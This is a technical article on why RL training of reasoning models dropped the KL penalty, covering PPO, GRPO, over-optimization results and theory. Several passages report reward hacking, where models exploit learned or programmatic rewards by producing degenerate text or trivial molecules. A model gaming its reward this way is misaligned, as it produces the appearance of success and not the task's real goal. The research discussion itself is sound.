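# Dropping the KL penalty in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

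## What the KL penalty is and why it was used with learned rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model. The standard version also subtracts a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the language model drifts from a frozen copy of itself. From early 2025, many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, reduced or removed the penalty. Their rewards came mostly from programs that check answers rather than from a model of human preferences.

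### Policy, reward and KL divergence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores response $y$ to prompt $x$. In RLHF it comes from the reward model, the network that learned people's preferences. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy of the model, usually saved after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

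Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose a question has three possible answers, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If training moves the policy to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the divergence is 0.80 ln 1.6 + 0.15 ln 0.5 + 0.05 ln 0.25, or about 0.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.25. RLHF puts the policy first, so the penalty is largest for responses that are likely under the policy but unlikely under the reference policy. A response with zero probability under the reference policy would receive an infinite penalty. Language models rarely give any token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of exactly zero, but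 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small.

The penalized objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The coefficient β is the price of one nat. If the first of the three answers earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, the objective takes these values:

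| Policy | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 (reference) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.38 |

The near-certain policy is the best of the three when β is low, but the middle one is best when β is high. In real training, the penalty is usually applied to each token as β times the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the trained policy and the reference policy, while the reward model's score arrives only at the end of the response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this form.

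### PPO, GRPO and three versions of one model

A language model has too many possible responses to score them all, so training uses samples. The model generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, an algorithm adjusts the weights, and the cycle repeats. The version of the model that generated the current batch is called the sampling policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each token it takes the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampling policy,

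$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right].$$

The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the response turned out than expected at that point. PPO gets the expectation from a value network, typically about as large as the policy. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it.

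Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value under the sampling policy. For example, if ε = 0.2 and that value is 0.10, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage improves the objective only up to 0.12. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability helps only down to 0.08. When the probability moves in the wrong direction, the minimum in the formula keeps the full decrease in the objective. The KL penalty does not appear in the formula because PPO-based RLHF subtracts it from the reward before computing the advantage.

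Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, dispenses with the value network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and compares each one with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one response in four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The penalty then stands in the objective as a term of its own:

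$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}\right]$$

This formula contains three versions of the same model. The current policy $\pi_\theta$ changes with every update. The sampling policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ stays fixed while the algorithm works through one batch, and the trainer then replaces it with the newest weights. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ normally stays fixed for the whole run. Clipping restrains how far the current policy moves from the sampling policy within each batch. Many small moves in the same direction can still take the model far from its starting point, and only the KL term penalizes that total distance.

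Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that PPO's limit on each step also makes the distance from the initial policy grow much more slowly. In their runs without a KL penalty, the distance still grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

### From melodies to language models

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes a reward while staying near a prior policy. Its first uses on sequence-generating networks did not involve learned rewards. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs and froze a copy of it. They then trained another copy with rewards for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key, and a penalty for diverging from the frozen network's distribution. They considered the rules an incomplete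 description of good music and relied on the frozen network for the rest. A version trained on the rules alone drifted until the frozen network assigned its notes about the same probability as random picks from the 38 available actions.

They also had a network write molecules as strings of characters, which a chemistry program scored. The network could exploit the score by repeating the one-letter molecule "N" or writing a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added penalties for both by hand.

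In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) later tested KL control on chatbots rewarded for signs of a good conversation, including the user's positive sentiment and the questions the bot asked. Without KL control, a bot asked a question and used the maximum of 30 tokens at every turn, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" People who chatted with the bots gave the KL-controlled versions total ratings between 14.0 and 14.7, against 10.6 to 11.9 for the rest. Preventing reward exploitation may not explain all of this benefit, because the bots learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations and KL control also kept them away from replies that the recordings did not cover.

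In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the penalty to a large pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, using reward models trained on human comparisons. Among their reasons were that the penalty acted as an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, and that it kept the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to maintain coherence and relevance.

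Two runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL and used a controller to adjust β after each batch. The controller divides the measured KL by the target and subtracts 1 to get the relative error $e$. It limits $e$ to between −0.2 and 0.2, then multiplies β by $1+0.1e$. If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 12, β rises by 2%, the largest increase the limit allows. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 10 nats for positive writing and 6 for vivid description. For summarization, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

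They also trained a model without the KL penalty. The reward was a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which estimated how positive a text was. The unpenalized model answered every prompt they printed with the same string of words, ending in "easily easily easily!", and the classifier rated its output 99.97% positive on average. With only an entropy bonus, which encourages randomness, the model produced a different kind of gibberish with the same score. Randomness was evidently not enough here, and the model needed something to keep its output close to ordinary language.

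### Over-optimization of a learned reward

The classifier had learned from real reviews, which were nothing like the text it ended up scoring. Every reward model has this weakness, because it is fitted to the responses that people compared and has to extrapolate to score very different ones. Reinforcement learning then searches for high scores, including scores that are high by mistake. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model had seen in training. When they optimized heavily against a reward model, its scores eventually became anti-correlated with what people preferred.

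Gao and colleagues measured this effect, called over-optimization, in a synthetic setting. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which smaller proxy reward models learned, and PPO trained policies on the proxies' scores. As training went on, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the distance from the initial policy, the gold score followed

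$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = a/b-1$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$, so their peaks came later and higher. More comparison data also helped. The size of the policy made little difference, and models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

These results strongly support limiting how far a policy moves when it is optimized against a learned reward, but they give much weaker support for using a KL penalty to do so. Gao and colleagues set β to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except one set, in which they varied it. In that set, the gold score depended only on the distance the policy had reached, whatever the value of β. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have. At a given distance,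 it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues tested only one policy size and one proxy size, and they warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run.

Later writers have interpreted the finding differently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes it to mean that some limit on KL matters, whatever its form, since stopping a run at a chosen KL is also regularization. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL distance, which conflicts with what Gao and colleagues measured. The broader pattern has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward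 model, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

Other work questions whether KL is the right distance to limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that directly models where the reward model's predictions are reliable. That method avoided over-optimization even at large KL distances, while the penalized policies over-optimized at smaller ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the penalty gives no protection when reward errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous overestimates are relatively common. A policy can then gain a great deal of false reward by shifting a tiny amount of probability onto a few badly overrated responses, which barely increases its KL distance.

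How large the KL budget should be is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of true quality with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learned from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move $K$ nats, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

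where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum reflects how much a policy can improve by moving $K$ nats. The second reflects how good the best response is likely to be among those that the comparisons covered. Once $K$ passes the second term, further movement cannot raise the bound and risks over-optimization. The budget therefore grows very slowly with data, by about 2.3 nats for a tenfold increase in comparisons. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Those experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not run PPO, so they test the budget and not the penalty.

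### DeepSeekMath and the move to verifiers

*DeepSeekMath* applied the penalty in reinforcement learning for mathematics. Shao and colleagues moved it from the reward to GRPO's loss, to avoid complicating the advantage calculation, and set β to 0.04. This value cannot be compared directly with Ziegler and colleagues' 0.03 or 0.1, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and averages the penalty over tokens. Shao and colleagues trained on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 responses per question, and accuracy on the competition-level MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

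Shao and colleagues updated the policy only once per batch. At that update, the current policy is the same as the sampling policy, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. The KL penalty was thus the only term in the objective that restrained drift. They also described an iterative variant in which the current policy becomes the new reference at the start of each round and the reward model continues training on fresh samples.

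*DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model even though its questions had checkable answers, so the old reason for a KL penalty still applied. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, such as a program that compares the final answer with the correct one or runs code against tests. The rest of the training loop can stay the same. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Nathan Lambert says the penalty now plays a smaller role because verifiable rewards are "much less prone to overoptimization."

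The argument is sound for the concern about reward models, because an exact answer checker does not extrapolate from human comparisons and is as accurate on strange responses as on familiar ones. But the other purposes of the penalty that Ziegler and colleagues listed do not depend on where the reward comes from. A program that checks only the final answer gives full reward to a correct number at the end of an unreadable page, and it gives no more reward for ten different solutions than for one solution repeated ten times. Replacing human preferences with a program does not rule out exploitation either. The molecule scorer in *Sequence Tutor* was also a program, and a string of carbon atoms was enough to exploit it.

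## The reasons the first recipes gave for dropping it

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and described a related model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason through GRPO and rule-based rewards. R1-Zero started from a base model, which had been trained to predict text but not fine-tuned on example answers. DeepSeek left out many training details, and other groups tried to reproduce the work. Three of their papers became the usual references for training with β = 0.

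Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, with PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They reported stable training with no KL penalty in either the reward or the loss. Their reasons for leaving it out were that it slowed learning, used computation, and added settings to tune and code to maintain. As in *DeepSeekMath*, they updated the policy only once per batch, so clipping had no effect. No term in their objective therefore limited drift, although a low learning rate kept each step small.

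*DAPO*, released on 17 March 2025 by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, covers its removal of the KL penalty in four sentences in its preliminaries. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without taking it far from where it began, but that a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge a great deal, "thus this restriction is not necessary."

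Four days later, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without two of its normalization steps. They argued that the penalty is meant to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier removes this concern. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference policy needs, and they wrote that it "potentially" improves performance, citing Hu and colleagues.

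Between them, the papers gave four reasons, and each would need different evidence.

| Reason | Given by | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward stays accurate | Liu and colleagues | Audits in which the verifier is as accurate on responses from late in an unpenalized run as on early ones |
| The policy must move far | *DAPO* | Measurements that place the best policies further from the reference than a penalized run can reach |
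| The reference model is costly | Hu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | Time and memory use in otherwise identical runs |
| Scores improve | Hu and colleagues, tentatively Liu and colleagues | Runs that differ only in β, with several values of β and several random seeds |

### Accuracy of the verifier

The argument about accuracy most directly answers the original case for the penalty. The three papers include no audit of their verifiers to support it, but two of the groups chose or rewrote questions to make grading easier. The *DAPO* researchers had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was an integer. For example, a problem with the answer 11 − 2√6 was changed to ask for 11 + 2 + 6, or 19. Hu and colleagues removed multiple-choice and proof questions, which their answer checker could not grade well. They also wrote that a minimal reward "leaves no room for potential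 reward hacking," which is a strong claim about any automatic grader.

A policy can learn things that do not carry over to new questions even when the verifier grades every training answer correctly. In most of the *DAPO* runs, the training reward rose steadily, but its final value often had little correlation with accuracy on validation questions. The researchers interpreted this as overfitting to the training set, but they did not test whether a limit on drift would have reduced it.

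### Distance from the starting point

*DAPO*'s argument is incomplete, because a model that can diverge a great deal may not need to, and an unnecessary restriction may do no harm. The penalty becomes an obstacle only if useful changes increase it by more than they increase the reward.

The length of the responses makes this plausible, because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. If training shifts the distribution by 0.01 nats per token on average, a 100-token summary accumulates 1 nat and a 5,000-token solution accumulates 50. At β = 0.04, a penalty subtracted from the reward comes to 0.04 for the summary and 2 for the solution, while a correct answer earns 1 in either case. GRPO divides both the reward term and the penalty by the length of the response, so the balance between them shifts in the same direction. The 5,000-token figure is realistic, since *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*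 (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, puts the typical response in *DAPO*'s training at around that length.

The starting model also matters. In RLHF the reference policy was usually a fine-tuned model whose behavior the developers wanted to preserve. The three papers' main results came from base models, and *DAPO*'s initially got almost nothing right on AIME 2024, a 30-question American mathematics competition. In Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, Nathan Lambert agreed that the penalty could be dropped when training starts from a base model, which has to change more to become a reasoning model. He thought the penalty could still help a model that already follows instructions.

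The papers disagree about how much a base model has to change. *DAPO* reports that its model almost never checked or reflected on its own steps early in training but did so later. Liu and colleagues found such behaviour before any reinforcement learning in nearly all the base models they examined, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which R1-Zero was made. They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 0.0% on five mathematics benchmarks with R1's prompt template and 38.2% with no template. If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent, the model may need to change only modestly. Measurements of KL divergence could help settle this, but neither paper relies on them for its argument.

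A more direct test of whether the penalty hinders learning had appeared in February 2025. Despite its title, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) kept the penalty and relaxed it only at certain tokens. Vassoyan and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 to add numbers of up to $N$ digits by writing out each step on a scratchpad. They then used reinforcement learning to extend it to numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

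The model often failed at a few points where it had to process an extra digit and tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. Vassoyan and colleagues called these critical tokens. A mistake at one of them always led to a wrong answer, and the pretrained model was noticeably less certain there than elsewhere. They therefore weighted the penalty by the pretrained model's certainty:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat J(s)^{k}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right],\qquad \hat J(s)=\frac{H_{\max}-H(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s))}{H_{\max}}$$

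Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token, $H$ is the entropy of the pretrained model's prediction and $H_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. The exponent $k$ sets how quickly the penalty fades as certainty falls. With $k=10$, for example, a certainty of 0.99 leaves about 90% of the penalty, and a certainty of 0.7 leaves less than 3%.

They compared the two penalties on a model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and was now learning to add eight-digit numbers. The weighted penalty gave clearly better accuracy, and the advantage held over a wide range of values for $k$. The probability of the right choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high under the weighted penalty, but frequently fell back to its initial level under the standard one.

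So a uniform penalty can block learning that the task requires, at least in a small model with a rigid answer format. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. But the changes that mattered most were concentrated in a few tokens, which supports a more selective penalty and gives little support for freeing the whole distribution. One weakness of their method is that it keeps the full penalty wherever the pretrained model is confident and wrong.

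### The cost of a reference model

The reference policy only runs one forward pass over each finished response, to compute the probabilities that the penalty needs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the standard estimates for a model with $N$ parameters: about $2N$ operations per token to generate a response, $6N$ to update the policy on it and $2N$ for the reference pass. The reference pass raises the total by 25%, from $8N$ to $10N$. Some trainers also compute the sampling policy's probabilities in a separate pass, and for them the reference pass raises the total by 20%, from $10N$ to $12N$.

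For a 32-billion-parameter model, the reference pass takes 64 billion operations per token. A *DAPO* batch contains 512 questions with 16 responses each, for a total of 8,192 responses. At 5,000 tokens per response, that is about 41 million tokens and $2.6\times10^{18}$ operations. A GPU sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, a reasonable rate for an Nvidia H100, would take about 1.8 hours, and a cluster of 128 would take less than a minute.

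The reference model's forward pass takes a smaller share of training time than of arithmetic. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) explains that a model generating text has to read its weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits it. A forward pass over a finished response processes all the tokens in parallel and uses the GPU much better.

*Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) provides measurements that can be used to estimate how much compute a reference model adds. Its GRPO setup had no reference model, but it did run a separate pass to compute the sampling policy's probabilities, which is the same kind of work. That pass took 0.14 of the 2.31 GPU-hours per training step in one setting and 0.32 of 4.02 in another. A reference model's pass would therefore add 6% to 8%, or almost 10% under the paper's lower estimate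 of generation time.

Some reports of larger savings are hard to interpret. *R3L* (2026) describes a method in which the model reflects on its attempts and retries, with no KL penalty. On mathematics questions, its generation phase took less time per step than that of the fastest of three methods that used a reference model, by 15% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 33% with a 4-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes this to skipping the reference model's pass, but the method also changes how responses are generated, so the comparison does not show how much time was saved by dropping the penalty alone.

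At two bytes per weight, the frozen reference copy used for the KL penalty takes 64 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model, most of the memory of an 80 GB GPU. With the widely used Adam optimizer and mixed-precision arithmetic, the policy's weights, gradients and optimizer data take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 GB. The reference copy adds an eighth to that, and a trainer can split it across many GPUs or keep it in CPU memory until it is needed.

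Hu and colleagues still trained a value network in their PPO setup, and it needed roughly as much memory as the policy. Dropping the reference model saved little by comparison. The saving mattered relatively more for *DAPO* and Dr. GRPO, which had no value network. Even there, saving about a tenth of the training time would be a weak reason to drop the penalty if it was useful.

### Better scores

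*DAPO*'s best-known result was 50% on AIME 2024 with the Qwen2.5-32B base model, against 47% for DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning on the same model. The paper credits four techniques. It raises the upper clipping limit, replaces questions on which every response is right or every response is wrong, averages the loss over all tokens instead of within each response first, and changes the treatment of responses that run too long. Removing the KL penalty is not one of the four. Nor does it appear in the paper's ablation table, which adds the techniques one after another, with the treatment of long responses split into two steps:

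| Configuration | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for excess length | 41 |
| + loss averaged over all tokens | 42 |
| + replacing questions with uniform results | 50 |

The paper's formula for GRPO includes the KL penalty, but the paper does not specify whether the 30-point baseline used it. If the baseline did not use the penalty, the table does not compare training with and without it. If the baseline did use it, the researchers removed it together with some other change, and the two effects cannot be separated from the table. Either way, none of the 20-point gain can be credited to dropping the penalty.

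Three of the five gains are also smaller than the 3.3 points that one AIME 2024 question is worth, although *DAPO*'s scores are averages over 32 attempts at the whole test. In Interconnects, Lambert wished that the paper had compared final performance more thoroughly. His rule of thumb was that new reinforcement learning methods that don't roughly double the baseline probably owe most of their gains to tuning or other confounding factors.

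Liu and colleagues set β to zero throughout, so their results, including 43.3% on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model, provide no evidence about the penalty's effect either. Of the three groups, only Hu and colleagues reported training the same model with and without the penalty, and the version without it scored higher. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists two other projects, SRPO and MiMo, that performed well without the penalty, and two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it and also reported substantial improvements. The successes without the penalty suggested that it was unnecessary for training reasoning models, but did not establish that it had made them perform worse.

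The three papers nevertheless helped make dropping the penalty a default. The GRPO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, sets β to zero unless the user changes it. Its documentation page, *GRPO Trainer*, notes that DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001. The page cites Hu and colleagues for the finding that the penalty is not essential, and the other two papers as examples of what has become common practice. With β at zero, the library neither loads the reference model nor records the KL divergence, so users who accept the default lose the standard measure of how far their model has moved from the reference model.

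## What theory says about training with and without the penalty

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, so simple arithmetic can test some of the reasons for dropping the penalty. The solution assumes an ideal optimizer that can choose any probability distribution, and training a neural network departs from that ideal in several ways.

### The optimal penalized policy

Among all possible distributions over responses, the one that maximizes the penalized objective is

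$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each response starts with its reference probability, gets multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β, and is divided by $Z$ so that the total is 1. The proof is short. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

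$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is a constant, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference policy gives probability 0.09 to a correct answer A, 0.01 to another correct answer B, and 0.90 to wrong answers. A and B could be two valid proofs of one theorem. The verifier gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities of A and B by 2.72 before renormalizing. Smaller values of β multiply them by far more:

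| β | A | B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.209 | 0.023 | 0.768 |
| 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.8996 | 0.09996 | 0.0004 |
| 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.10 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

A is nine times as likely as B in every row, because both earn the same reward and get the same multiplier.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of a correct answer are 1 to 9. The evidence multiplies these odds by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the evidence becomes conclusive and the posterior approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers, which gives A a probability of 0.9 and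 B a probability of 0.1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model. Anyone can sample from it without training by drawing responses from the reference policy until the verifier accepts one.

On this reading, the penalty serves a purpose even when the reward is perfect, because it incorporates the prior. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing β. Dymetman's partial remedy is to choose a target success rate and calculate β from it. A 90% target requires β = 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, but β = 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. A single β therefore sets different target success rates for easy and hard questions.

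### What changes at β = 0

The objective has one best policy for any positive β, however small. When β is exactly zero, every mixture of A and B earns the maximum reward of 1, whether it is 90/10, 50/50 or all A, so the training algorithm determines which mixture the model reaches.

Plain gradient ascent favours A. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner that has one adjustable score per answer and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The ratio between two answers then changes at the rate

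$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}=p_A a_A-p_B a_B,$$

where $a$ is the advantage, the reward minus the current average reward. A and B both start with an advantage of 0.9, so the rate is 0.9 × (0.09 − 0.01) = 0.072, and A pulls ahead simply because it was already likelier. If all wrong answers count as one action, solving the equations makes A about 73 times as likely as B when 90% of answers are correct, and about 240 times as likely at 99%.

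Sinha and colleagues write that the equation also holds with KL regularization, but their theorem covers only the expected reward. With a positive β, this learner can converge only to the optimal policy, where the ratio is nine.

Letting the policy move far from its starting point does not by itself eliminate B. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, describe a procedure that solves the penalized problem, makes the solution the new reference and repeats. Each round multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, so wrong answers become less likely but the ratio of A to B stays at nine to one. The iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath* resembles this procedure.

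Researchers disagree about whether the penalized optimum is diverse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that it cannot collapse, because every response the reference policy can produce keeps a nonzero probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that with a low β and equal rewards it tends to concentrate on one kind of answer. Both claims are compatible with the formula, because a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. If the reference policy makes one of two equally rewarded answers a million times as likely as the other, the optimum does too, at any β. That concentration comes from the reference policy, since the ideal optimum preserves the ratios among equally correct responses, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with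 Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*.

Even a slight difference in rewards creates new concentration. If A earned 1.01 because of a small formatting bonus, its probability relative to B's would grow by a factor of 1.28 at β = 0.04 and by a factor of 22,000 at β = 0.001. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues use 0.001, DeepSeek-R1's value, as their example of a coefficient so low that effectively only one solution remains.

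### The price of full correctness

We can check *DAPO*'s argument about distance by calculating the minimum divergence that correctness requires. If the reference policy succeeds with probability $p$, the filtered model raises every correct answer's probability by a factor of $1/p$. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore $\log(1/p)$, and Dymetman proves that no other fully correct policy is as close. In the example, $p = 0.1$, so the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 0.04, the KL penalty is 0.09 and the expected reward rises by 0.90, so an ideal optimizer would adopt the filtered model.

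The price stays affordable even for questions that the reference policy almost never solves:

| Reference success rate | Minimum KL (nats) | Cost at β = 0.04 | Average samples per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.28 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.55 | 1,000,000 |

The penalty reaches the full reward of 1 for a correct answer only at 25 nats, which corresponds to a success rate of about 1 in 70 billion.

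GRPO's rescaling of rewards weakens the penalty further. The advantages of right and wrong answers differ by $1/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, where $s$ is the current success rate. This gap is at least 2, compared with 1 for the raw rewards, so a given β has at most half its nominal strength. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the resulting sequence of policies, assuming that each round finds the exact optimum and ignores clipping. In the worked example at β = 1, his formula leads to a success rate of about 45%, compared with 23% for the raw reward.

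Response length does not appear in $\log(1/p)$. In the earlier example of a 5,000-token solution, correctness may require only 2.3 of the 50 nats. This considerably weakens the claim that a penalty of ordinary strength prevents a model from learning to reason. A real model may still be unable to become correct without a lot of incidental drift, and the penalty applies to all of that drift.

### Rare successes and limited models

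Sampling is a more serious obstacle than the penalty, as the last column of the table shows. An algorithm can reinforce only the responses it samples, and Shu and colleagues find that shifting the policy onto rare correct answers takes on the order of $1/p$ reference samples. With 16 responses per question, as in *DAPO*, a one-in-a-million solution would almost never appear, and removing the penalty does not help with this.

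When a group contains just one success, all the update's information about success comes from that response. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows how noisy this makes GRPO and notes that neither clipping nor a KL penalty removes the noise. In the example, a group of 16 includes at least one correct answer 81% of the time but includes B only 15% of the time, so most updates contain no evidence that B works.

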